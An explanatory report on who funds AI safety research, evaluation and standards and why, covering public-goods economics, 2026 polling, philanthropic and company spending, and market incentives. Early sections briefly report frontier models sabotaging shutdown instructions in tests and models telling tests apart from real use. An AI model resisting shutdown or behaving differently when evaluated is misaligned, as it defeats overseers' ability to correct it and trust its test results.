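# Who funds and motivates AI safety research, standards and evaluation, and why

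## What is AI safety work, and has the public asked for it?

AI safety research is work to understand and reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems may do, from everyday errors to catastrophes. Evaluation and standards-setting have developed alongside it. Evaluators run structured tests of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can get it to do. Standards bodies write agreed specifications and procedures that others can use to check a product or an organisation. AI companies, philanthropists and governments fund the work, and some of the people who do it in effect contribute too, by accepting less pay than they could earn elsewhere.

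Most of the people whom AI safety work might protect never asked for it and will never be charged for it. An economist would expect such a service to be scarce, and would ask why anyone supplies it at all.

### Research, evaluation and standards

One problem in AI safety is how to switch a system off reliably. The AI Policy Institute notes in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that, in controlled tests, frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their day) have sabotaged instructions to shut down. Academics were treating reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem before the current generation of models existed. A safety researcher might look for a training method that stops a model from interfering with its own shutdown, or for a way to detect the interference from outside. The product is knowledge, usually in the form of a paper or code.

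An evaluation produces a finding about one particular model. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies tested new models before releasing them in 2025. The companies could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. In one common type of test, some novices use the model and others use only a search engine, and evaluators compare how far each group gets with a task that stands in for the dangerous one. Evaluation also depends on research, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a reassuring result may show only how the model behaves in tests.

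The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical sister body published the standard ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It lists what an organisation must do to manage its AI systems, such as assigning responsibility and assessing risks, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. It doesn't set a level of safety that a model has to reach. Company safety frameworks look similar, but each company writes its own and can rewrite it, so the framework isn't based on an agreement with anyone else. It describes how the company plans to manage risk as its models improve. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

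Some AI safety work is a public good, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they paid, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. A published method for reliably shutting down an AI system fits this definition well, because competitors can read it for free and it lowers the risk even for people who have never heard of it. Other safety work can earn money. A company that finds a way to make its chatbot err less often can keep the method secret and sell the better chatbot. Evaluators can sell confidential reports to model developers, ISO charges for copies of its standards, and auditors charge for certificates.

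Safety work can also benefit the public when parts of it are kept secret. Evaluators often have to keep their test questions private, because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability being tested. If a private test leads a company to hold back a dangerous model, people who never saw the result are safer, and nobody can charge them for that protection.

### Who gains and who pays

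Safety work mostly concerns externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people who were not part of the decision that caused them. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer losses that do not appear in the developer's accounts. The accounts also omit the benefit to them when a test leads the developer to fix the weakness. Patients get this benefit whether or not they help pay for the test, so each can leave others to pay, which economists call free riding.

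*The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (Paul Samuelson, 1954) gave the standard rule for how much of a public good a society should have. Someone buying an ordinary good, such as a loaf of bread, compares its price with their own benefit. Everyone enjoys the same unit of a public good at once, so its cost should be compared with the benefits summed over everyone. A society should supply a single project if that sum exceeds the cost. If the good comes in larger or smaller amounts, the society should keep adding units until the summed benefit of the next unit has fallen to its cost.

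Suppose a testing programme costs $10 million and lowers the expected harm to each of 100 million people by $1. That harm could be a risk of death. If a death is valued at $10 million, cutting one person's chance of dying by one in ten million is worth $1, and doing so for 100 million people would save ten lives on average. The total benefit is $100 million, ten times the cost, so the programme passes Samuelson's test. Yet anyone who paid for it alone would spend $10 million to gain $1. Splitting the cost would take only 10 cents from each person, but collecting 10 cents from a stranger costs more than 10 cents, and each person does better by keeping the money while the others pay.

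An AI company has more at stake than a member of the public does, because victims may sue it and customers may leave. If the company bears 5% of the harm, the programme saves it $5 million and costs it $10 million, so it declines. It would fund the whole programme out of self-interest only if its share exceeded 10%. A donor who cares about strangers also counts the benefit to them. If the donor values a stranger's dollar at *w* dollars, the programme is worth about 100*w* million dollars to the donor. Someone who has the $10 million and values a stranger's dollar at more than 10 cents therefore funds the whole programme, and everyone else benefits without paying.

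Funders can usually choose how much to spend on a programme. Suppose each further dollar of testing prevents less harm than the one before. The company with its 5% share stops once the next dollar would prevent less than $20 of harm, because it would save less than the dollar it spent. A donor who values strangers' dollars at exactly 10 cents stops at $10. Under Samuelson's condition, spending continues until the next dollar prevents only $1 of harm. A company can therefore fund testing sincerely, and a donor generously, and both can still spend far less than would be worthwhile, so the existence of funding is no evidence that there is enough of it.

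The sums in the example are invented. Nobody knows how much a given test saves a given person, and asking people is difficult too. Samuelson saw that if people are taxed according to the benefit they report, each has a selfish reason to understate the benefit. Polls have the opposite problem, because respondents who will never get a bill can ask for as much safety as they like.

### When another funder arrives

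In *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian worked out whether total funding for a public good, such as testing, rises when a government adds to what a philanthropist already pays. In their model, each person cares only about private consumption and the total amount of the public good, no matter who paid for it. If *x* is a donor's consumption, *w* is the donor's wealth, *G* is the total and *H* is what others give, then the donor's budget is *x* + *G* = *w* + *H*. Other people's gifts count exactly like extra wealth, except that the donor cannot spend them on private consumption.

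Say the philanthropist gives $10 million a year to testing, and the government then taxes her $4 million and spends it on the same testing. Only the route the money takes has changed, so she cuts her gift to $6 million and the total stays at $10 million. Economists call this complete crowding out. If the $4 million comes instead from taxpayers who were giving nothing, she is in effect $4 million richer. Suppose she puts 10 cents of each extra dollar into testing. She now wants a total of $10.4 million, so she gives $6.4 million, and the government's $4 million adds $400,000 of testing.

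James Andreoni's *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) changes one assumption by having donors also value making the gift themselves, for the satisfaction or standing it brings. He called this motive "warm glow". Someone else's money then does not fully replace their own. If warm glow were the philanthropist's only motive and other taxpayers supplied the $4 million, she would still give $10 million, for a total of $14 million. With mixed motives, the total would be between $10.4 million and $14 million.

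How donors respond when a government starts funding the same work may indicate their motives. Those who withdraw may look less committed but care most about the result, while those who stay may simply enjoy giving. The response is hard to interpret, however. A philanthropist who stops funding a testing programme may fund research on shutdown instead, so that gifts to the project fall but gifts to the field do not. Donations can also fall because charities change their behaviour. In a study of more than 8,000 charities, Andreoni and Payne (2011) estimated that a government grant crowded out about 75% of its value in private gifts, mainly because charities that received grants did less fundraising. A fall in donations after a grant may therefore be weak evidence of what donors want.

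### What people tell pollsters

In October 2026, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked US adults about the pace of AI development. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting the workforce. Only about half said so about promoting innovation.

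*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with different wordings, because a single question can mislead. All five used probability samples of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults, meaning that the pollster selected people at random instead of taking whoever signed up, as an opt-in panel does. In June, the Pew Research Center asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. The favourable share varies with the question, but it does not exceed the unfavourable share in any of the five surveys. Opinion has also become more negative. Pew found about two concerned Americans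 for each excited one when it first asked in 2021, and more than five in 2026.

People can worry about AI without asking for safety work. Questions about compulsory testing and outside standards come closer to measuring demand for it, and several pollsters asked them in 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about independent standards. The polling firm Verasight asked about outside review before release in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters several versions of the question. The Hill reported a poll of Republicans by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026).

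| Pollster, 2026 | What respondents judged | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 1,202 US adults, random sample | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Verasight, June | Independent review before deployment | 1,690 US adults | 89% support |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory safety testing before release | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in web panels | 71% support, 13% oppose |
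| AI Policy Institute, June | Required or voluntary review of the most capable models | The same voters | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, in The Hill, May | Mandatory testing, voluntary testing or none | Republican voters | 71%, 17% and 12% |

Much of the gap between 89% and 71% may come from the answer options. All of Verasight's respondents took a side on a companion question about publishing safety-test results, with no "not sure" among the answers. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 16% were not sure about mandatory testing. Excluding them raises support from 71% to about 85%.

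Sponsors may also have influenced the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid for the poll in which 75% of Massachusetts voters backed a state bill that would, among other things, make major AI developers write safety frameworks, as the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2026) disclosed. Anthropic has long favoured stronger oversight than many of its competitors do. The AI Policy Institute's use of opt-in panels is a further weakness. Roser excludes such polls because 20% of Americans under 30 agreed in one that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to a random panel. Still, Quinnipiac University, which used a random sample, found more support for compulsory standards than the advocacy group found for compulsory testing. Sponsorship does not seem to explain the majority support, though it may well affect which questions pollsters ask.

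It is less clear how far people would go for the sake of safety. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News (2026), in *Will AI harm humans?*, reported from a survey of 2,051 adults in the same month that very few would stop AI completely. The results probably differ because the questions did, since Quinnipiac asked about a temporary stop. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China in AI. It is unclear how they would rank that against safety, as Claims Journal (2026) noted in *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*.

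The majorities mainly favour a rule that binds companies. AI Policy Institute respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Fox News, 2026) found that 54% of registered voters would give the technology industry a great deal of responsibility for regulation, and 51% would give it to the federal government. In Anthropic's own survey, Americans ranked legal liability for harm highest (47%) among the ways to make AI benefit humanity, followed closely by putting safety ahead of growth (44%). In the $10 million example, respondents would like to raise the company's 5% share of the harm until testing pays for itself, a coherent demand that economists would recognise. This differs from asking a foundation or the taxpayer to fund research on shutdown, even though 86% of the AI Policy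 Institute's sample wanted a "guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful systems and no one yet knows how to guarantee one.

### From opinion to demand

People give up nothing by answering a poll. Quinnipiac's question did include a tradeoff of sorts, slower AI development, but most respondents don't expect that to affect them, and some would welcome it. Asking them to accept a higher tax or a more expensive subscription would be a harder test of their support.

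Public opinion on the details seems thin. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether an Anthropic model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to say. The public's concern is also broader than the one that drives much safety research. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of adults rated the risks to society as high. Asked to explain why in their own words, they most often mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections (27%). Control of AI came up in 17% of the explanations, or from about one in ten of all adults. A year later, 73% of respondents told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Some of the rise may be real, since warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news by then,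 but a question that names extinction will draw more worry about it than an open-ended question.

However, people do raise the subject of rules without being prompted by pollsters. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults speaking about how they felt about AI, and lack of regulation was among the most common worries, along with job loss and misinformation.

Purchases, donations and votes would be stronger evidence, but each is hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. This doesn't show that users are content with the safety on offer, because a worried user who gives up a chatbot loses the chatbot and leaves the risk to everyone, including herself, almost unchanged. Her purchases can reward a company for a product that makes fewer mistakes, but they give her hardly any way to reduce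 the chance of catastrophe. Small donations are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the example, a person who values the programme at its full $1 still gains nothing by sending in 10 cents, so a shortage of small donors would be compatible with either strong demand or none.

Voting is the natural way to seek a public good, because it takes little effort and can make everyone pay. But one vote has to cover every issue, so a voter can prefer the candidate who is stricter on AI and still vote on the cost of living. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found, five weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. In the same poll, 16% had no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with between 4% and 6% for each of the other six issues.

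That could change quickly. In a conversation in the magazine The Argument, one participant recalled the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls had shown that overturning it was unpopular, but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. Another participant feared that a crisis would make AI a voting issue in the same way.

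Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a majority can want something for years without organising to get it. Each member of a large group gets only a small share of the benefit from the group's success, and gets it whether or not they helped. Large groups therefore organise only when someone can compel members to contribute, as a state does with taxes, or can offer them something that non-members do not get, as a trade union does with insurance or legal help. Small groups organise more easily. If three companies each bear 5% of the harm in the $10 million example, the programme saves them $15 million between them, and three companies can meet and agree on how to split the bill. A company that bears more than 10% of the harm would gain even if it paid for the whole programme itself.

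The same arithmetic applies to lobbying about the rules. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that AI billionaires, including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterms by March to elect AI-friendly candidates and press for light regulation. A small change in the rules can repay such a sum for someone with a large stake in an AI company. But a voter who would gain only a dollar's worth of safety from strict rules has little reason even to call Congress. Anthropic, which paid for the Massachusetts poll, is on the stricter side of the argument but also has a large stake in the outcome.

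Survey respondents' opposition to a new data centre in their own community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September, according to Claims Journal. Communities across the country also protested, and many candidates from both parties ran against AI expansion. The complaints were about electricity bills, water and noise, which affect a few thousand neighbours who can find one another and block a particular building. Olson would have expected the public to organise against data centres before it organised over model testing, whichever danger it thought was greater.

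Olson thought his theory was a poor guide to philanthropic lobbies, whose supporters act on behalf of others. A donor who values a stranger's dollar at more than 10 cents fits this exception, and one such donor with $10 million can pay for something that 100 million beneficiaries would never manage to buy together.

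## How much money is spent, and where does it come from?

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

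Governments, venture investors and AI companies also pay for safety work, but the known sums measure very different things, so adding them would be a mistake.

| Who pays | Known sum | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropists | $209 million from the two largest funders in 2024; $566 million from eight funders in 2025; $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | Grants approved or planned |
| Governments | $339 million, mostly since 2023 | Programme budgets, often for several years |
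| Venture investors | $268 million since 2023 | Shares in five start-ups |
| AI companies, on their own safety work | Unknown | Salaries and computing power |

Philanthropy is the best documented of the four. Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, had figures for 13 funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) on November 1, 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
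|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Its own projection |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100m | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Expected payments from its main round |
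| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15m | $40m | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Ten months of grants, scaled to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | About $10m | Yearly share of a €50m pledge |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Ten months of donations, scaled to a year |
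| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Money left by its predecessor |

Philanthropic funding seems to have more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, to $1.85 billion. However, the five largest entries for 2026, which total $1.65 billion, are all projections, targets, ceilings or estimates. Macroscopic's $100 million also has to cover its giving to animal welfare and democracy. The 2025 total is probably too low because it leaves out Astralis, which distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

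Funding can turn out higher or lower than planned. SFF expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. The Navigation Fund, a foundation that isn't in the table, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund concluded that the money seems never to have materialised.

### Why the totals disagree

Manifund's figure for Coefficient in 2025 is $409 million, which is $58 million more than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million. Manifund added up two funds in Coefficient's public database, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund ($324.3 million) and the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund ($85.0 million). This total may well be too high, because the second fund is not limited to AI. But the first fund alone is about $27 million less than Coefficient's own figure, so that amount must either be in another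 fund or be missing from the database.

The database is missing large grants for 2026. In mid-October it listed $287 million from the two funds for the year, less than Coefficient had committed in August alone. It left out $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation doing alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). It also left out more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into the field. These three grants would raise the total to about $527 million, so nearly half of the expected $1 billion was either unpublished or still to come. Totals for past years also change. In the two weeks to October 1, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

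All of these figures are commitments, money that a funder has promised or approved, and payments can lag far behind. For example, Coefficient's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The grant adds $68 million to the 2026 total if counted at approval, but about $23 million if counted in equal yearly payments. Inside Philanthropy, as cited by Manifund, reported that the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes by late September and paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November, so its $250 million in the table is particularly uncertain.

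Double counting affects the total less. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants, so the same dollar can appear in two rows. Some of the Transformative AI Fund's $4 million also reaches projects through Lightcone Commons, a service that helps donors pool their grantmaking. Even if all the money in the rows for BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund also appeared elsewhere, removing it would cut the 2026 total by only $23 million.

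The definition of safety makes a much larger difference. For 2024, the public database shows about $28 million of technical safety grants from Open Philanthropy, while the organisation put the figure at about $50 million. Coefficient's $168 million for the same year also includes security and fieldbuilding. On Coefficient's own consistent series, the money roughly doubled to $351 million in 2025, but comparing that with the $28 million would give a twelvefold increase.

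Manifund also runs Trace, a larger database of more than 4,900 grants totaling $3.5 billion. It is useful for looking up a particular grant, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the topic labels and that some totals are its own guesses. Trace lists $25 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026, while the bulletin, which Manifund also publishes, lists $40 million.

### From one funder to several

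Open Philanthropy gave about $1.2 million to technical AI safety in 2015 and $43 million in 2017. Most of the increase came from a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. One estimate from the time put the whole field's 2017 spending at $9 million, which cannot have included that grant. Open Philanthropy's technical safety giving peaked at about $82 million in 2021. The FTX Future Fund gave AI safety perhaps $32 million in 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt that November and some grantees had to return their money.

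Governments began funding AI safety on a large scale in 2023, when the UK announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. A July 2026 dataset of 323 documented events in AI safety between 2005 and June 2026 includes 79 itemised grants worth about $764 million. Philanthropists account for $415 million of that money, governments for $339 million (44%), and a fund set up by AI companies for the remaining $9 million.

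The dataset's author concluded that government money had overtaken philanthropy around 2023, but cautioned that many government entries are programme budgets rather than payments, such as Canada's 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Recent years also contain more events partly because the author searched them more thoroughly. The dataset keeps itemised grants separate from funders' annual totals, since adding them would count the same money twice. Open Philanthropy's funding comes to $177 million by one method and $305 million by the other. The dataset lists $24 million for SFF in 2024, but SFF's homepage lists $41 million.

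The dataset also predates Coefficient's September 2026 statement. Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025, more than the dataset's government total for several years. Philanthropists therefore probably commit more each year than governments do, even if governments committed more for a while.

Unlike grant-makers, venture capital investors expect their money back with a profit. The author found $268 million of venture capital in five start-ups and kept it out of the grant totals. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, raised $50 million. Protect AI raised $108.5 million to secure AI systems against attack, and the security company Palo Alto Networks later bought it for $634.5 million. A list that counted only research on catastrophic risks would leave out much of this investment.

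Philanthropic money is becoming less concentrated. According to Manifund, Coefficient provided 72% of it in 2025 and will provide about 54% in 2026 if all plans are carried out. Money from everyone else would grow from $157 million to about $850 million, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. But some of the funds rely on the same donors. SFF's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, though in 2026 Moskovitz agreed to pay $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round. Both men also support Lightcone Commons. An applicant whom Coefficient turns down can now try several other funds, but some of their money also comes from Moskovitz.

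### What AI companies spend on their own safety work

It is hard to work out safety spending from company accounts, because safety researchers share offices, staff and computers with everyone else. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That figure includes both safety research, such as experiments on reliable shutdown, and the training of the next Claude model. Anthropic treats its computing power as one pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between uses.

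Outsiders therefore count safety staff. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Parmy Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The numbers ranged from around 200 at OpenAI to a reported two or three at xAI. Mentat also points out that Olson's count has no definition of "safety". The term could cover both people who remove abusive content and people who study whether models deceive their developers, and including or excluding the first group could change the total several times over.

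The count also dates from March 2026, and these companies are growing fast. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September.

One can estimate safety spending by multiplying the number of safety staff by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover benefits, offices and equipment. An early estimate of this kind, made when Anthropic had 164 employees, put spending on the safety teams of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. If each of the 373 people in the 2026 count cost their employer $1 million a year, the total would be $373 million.

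This method misses most of the computing power, which may well cost more than the staff. If safety work used 1% of Anthropic's $5.93 billion, it would have cost $59 million in six months. At 10%, it would have cost $593 million, more than the eight philanthropic funders gave in all of 2025. These published figures don't rule out either share, so we can't tell whether AI companies or philanthropists spend more on safety.

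Publications are another possible measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) took the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, and had an AI model judge how likely each was to be about safety. The safety share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen steadily at Anthropic. One caveat in the analysis is that the fall may only mean Anthropic has more products to write about. The analysis also gives a short post the same weight as a year-long project. The method is better for tracking what a company chooses to publicise than for measuring what it spends.

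Companies also support outside research, sometimes without giving cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund leaves this out of its table. Spread evenly, the computing power would be worth $50 million a year to researchers who would otherwise have bought the same amount, and less to those who need money for salaries.

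### Compared with the cost of building AI

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, which implies operating costs of about $12.7 billion. OpenAI's costs that year were $34 billion, according to a leaked financial statement that capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes as verified by the Financial Times. The eight philanthropic funders' $566 million was about 1.2% of the two companies' combined costs.

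That comparison includes the cost of serving and selling to customers, which has little to do with making models more capable. A narrower comparison uses only Anthropic's $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much in about eight weeks as all 13 philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. Some of Anthropic's spending is itself safety work, so neither comparison cleanly separates safety from development.

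By Samuelson's rule, whether safety work gets too little money depends on how much harm the next dollar would prevent, so a small ratio does not prove underfunding. A method for shutting down a model may cost far less to find than the model cost to build. A shortage of people may also limit safety work more than money does at the moment. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on its growth.

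## When is safety profitable for an AI company?

AI companies may well spend more on safety than philanthropists do, and some of that spending would make sense even for a company that cared only about profit. Such a company would pay for safety work as long as the next dollar returned more than a dollar in sales, cheaper recruitment or avoided damages. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) mostly analyse AI companies as if they wanted only profit. They find this implausible, noting that the people who run, fund and staff such companies care how their products affect others. All three were at OpenAI at the time. They use the assumption as a worst case, and warn that treating companies as profit-driven can help to make them so. The assumption also helps in judging motives, because spending on safety work that pays for itself is not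 evidence for or against a company's sincerity.

### Six ways to profit from safety

A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is easier to sell. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects AI companies to work hard on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, because a company that eliminated them would have a large advantage over its competitors. Customers see these errors often enough to notice an improvement, but they can't judge the risk of a catastrophe this way. If a model would help someone start an epidemic once in 20 years, its users couldn't tell it from a safe one in most years, and a company that skipped the work of preventing this could release its model sooner.

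Business customers also worry about what a model might cost them when it fails. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) values an AI investment at its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, *E* − *λσ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the return and *λ* is the buyer's dislike of risk. Suppose an airline expects a chatbot to save it $10 million, with a *σ* of $6 million and a *λ* of 1. The chatbot is then worth $4 million to it. Safety work that cut *σ* to $3 million would raise this to $7 million, and the AI company could charge for the difference. To keep up sales, some AI providers have even offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. But the airline will pay more for a safer model only if it can recognise one, which is hard because AI systems are complex and change quickly. Buyers also tend to worry less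 about risk during a boom. Even a well-informed airline will pay only to reduce its own losses.

A good reputation can make up for what customers can't check themselves, if they can tell one company from another. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against the whole US nuclear industry. Trout thinks an AI disaster could turn them against the whole AI industry. If so, a careful company would suffer for a careless competitor's accident, and until then the careless company would benefit from everyone else's good record. Nuclear operators responded to Three Mile Island by policing one another, with unusual success, but they were backed by a federal regulator that could revoke an operator's licence.

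Safety may also help a company recruit. Askell and colleagues point out that technology employees have shown they care a great deal about the social effects of what they build. If 1,000 researchers each wanted an extra $100,000 a year to work for a company they thought reckless, a reputation for caution would save their employer $100 million a year. But the company only has to do enough to convince them. It also gains little if competitors look equally careful or if researchers mainly want to work on the strongest models.

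Legal liability differs from the other incentives because it can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought its product or worked for it. Safety work then saves the company the damages it would otherwise have paid. For this to work, victims must discover what harmed them, trace it to the company and win in court, and the company must have enough money to cover the damages. It can be unclear whether the developer or the business that deployed the model should pay.

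An insurer that pays those damages has a reason to charge careful companies less, if it can tell which ones are careful. Trout, who works for an AI insurer that did not fund his article, reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as hallucinations and copyright violations. But insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI. Their policies almost certainly already exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap what the insurer pays on any single claim. So a developer might get a discount for preventing small accidents, but is unlikely to get one for preventing a catastrophe.

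### How a safer model earns money

An AI company often sells its model to other businesses, which use it to serve the public. The AI company may then pay for safety while those businesses get much of the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model. Each agency decides how much safety training to add to its own version, and finally the agencies compete for travellers. The provider and the agencies anticipate the later steps, so the provider invests only if it expects to recover the money in fees.

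Safety affects an agency's cost per unit sold:

*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*

Here *n* is the effective amount of safety data used to train the agency's version of the model, and *a* is the cost that would remain after perfect training. The penalty for imperfect training is *b* when *n* = 1, and *β* determines how fast it shrinks as *n* grows. If *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.5, the cost is 0.50 at *n* = 1, 0.40 at *n* = 4 and 0.35 at *n* = 16. The first three extra units of data reduce the cost by 0.10, while the next twelve reduce it by 0.05, an eighth as much per unit.

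Each agency adds data until another unit would cost more than it saves, so it has a target total and supplies whatever the provider has not. If the target is 16 and the provider contributes 4, the agency adds 12. If the provider raises its contribution to 9, the agency adds only 7. The provider's extra data replaces data the agency would have added, so the chatbot is no safer for travellers. It becomes safer only if the provider contributes more than 16.

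Competition raises the amount of safety data each agency aims for. An agency with lower costs wins business from the others, and this switch raises its own profit but not the industry's. Let *γ* measure how similar the agencies' services are, from near 0 for services that hardly compete to near 1 for almost identical ones. With four agencies and a *γ* of 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that half of what an agency gains by cutting its costs comes from its competitors' profits. If *β* is again 0.5, each agency aims for about 59% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit, so the agencies would earn more if they could all agree to lower their safety targets.

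The same four agencies invest too much for their own interests, but they aim about 8% too low once travellers' interests as consumers are counted too. Travellers benefit when lower costs lead to lower prices. The agencies would aim too high by this measure only if competition were fiercer. The calculation leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to travellers, which would raise the ideal level further if training could prevent most of it.

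The provider may invest too little even from the industry's point of view. Its work saves every agency money, but it spends its own money before they bargain over fees, and the agencies keep part of the saving. Suppose they pay a flat subscription and the provider has half the bargaining power, so it gets 50 cents of each dollar it saves them. Its general safety data is also less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own, which Tsoy models by raising the provider's data to a power below 1. If that power is 0.5, the provider invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies are still adding data themselves. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but they each negotiate separately, so this doesn't happen.

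In that range, the provider's shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the chatbot less safe, because the agencies make up the difference. The shortfall does reduce safety when the provider's best investment would have gone beyond the agencies' target. More customers give the provider more reason to invest, because the same work earns fees from all of them. With enough customers, the provider may do all the safety training itself.

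The model is also a reason for caution about liability. If a court moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider charges higher fees and nobody invests more. New liability raises investment if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise it may shrink the business so much that investment falls. In the model, a legal minimum for safety never lowers investment, but a very strict one could lead the agencies to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market.

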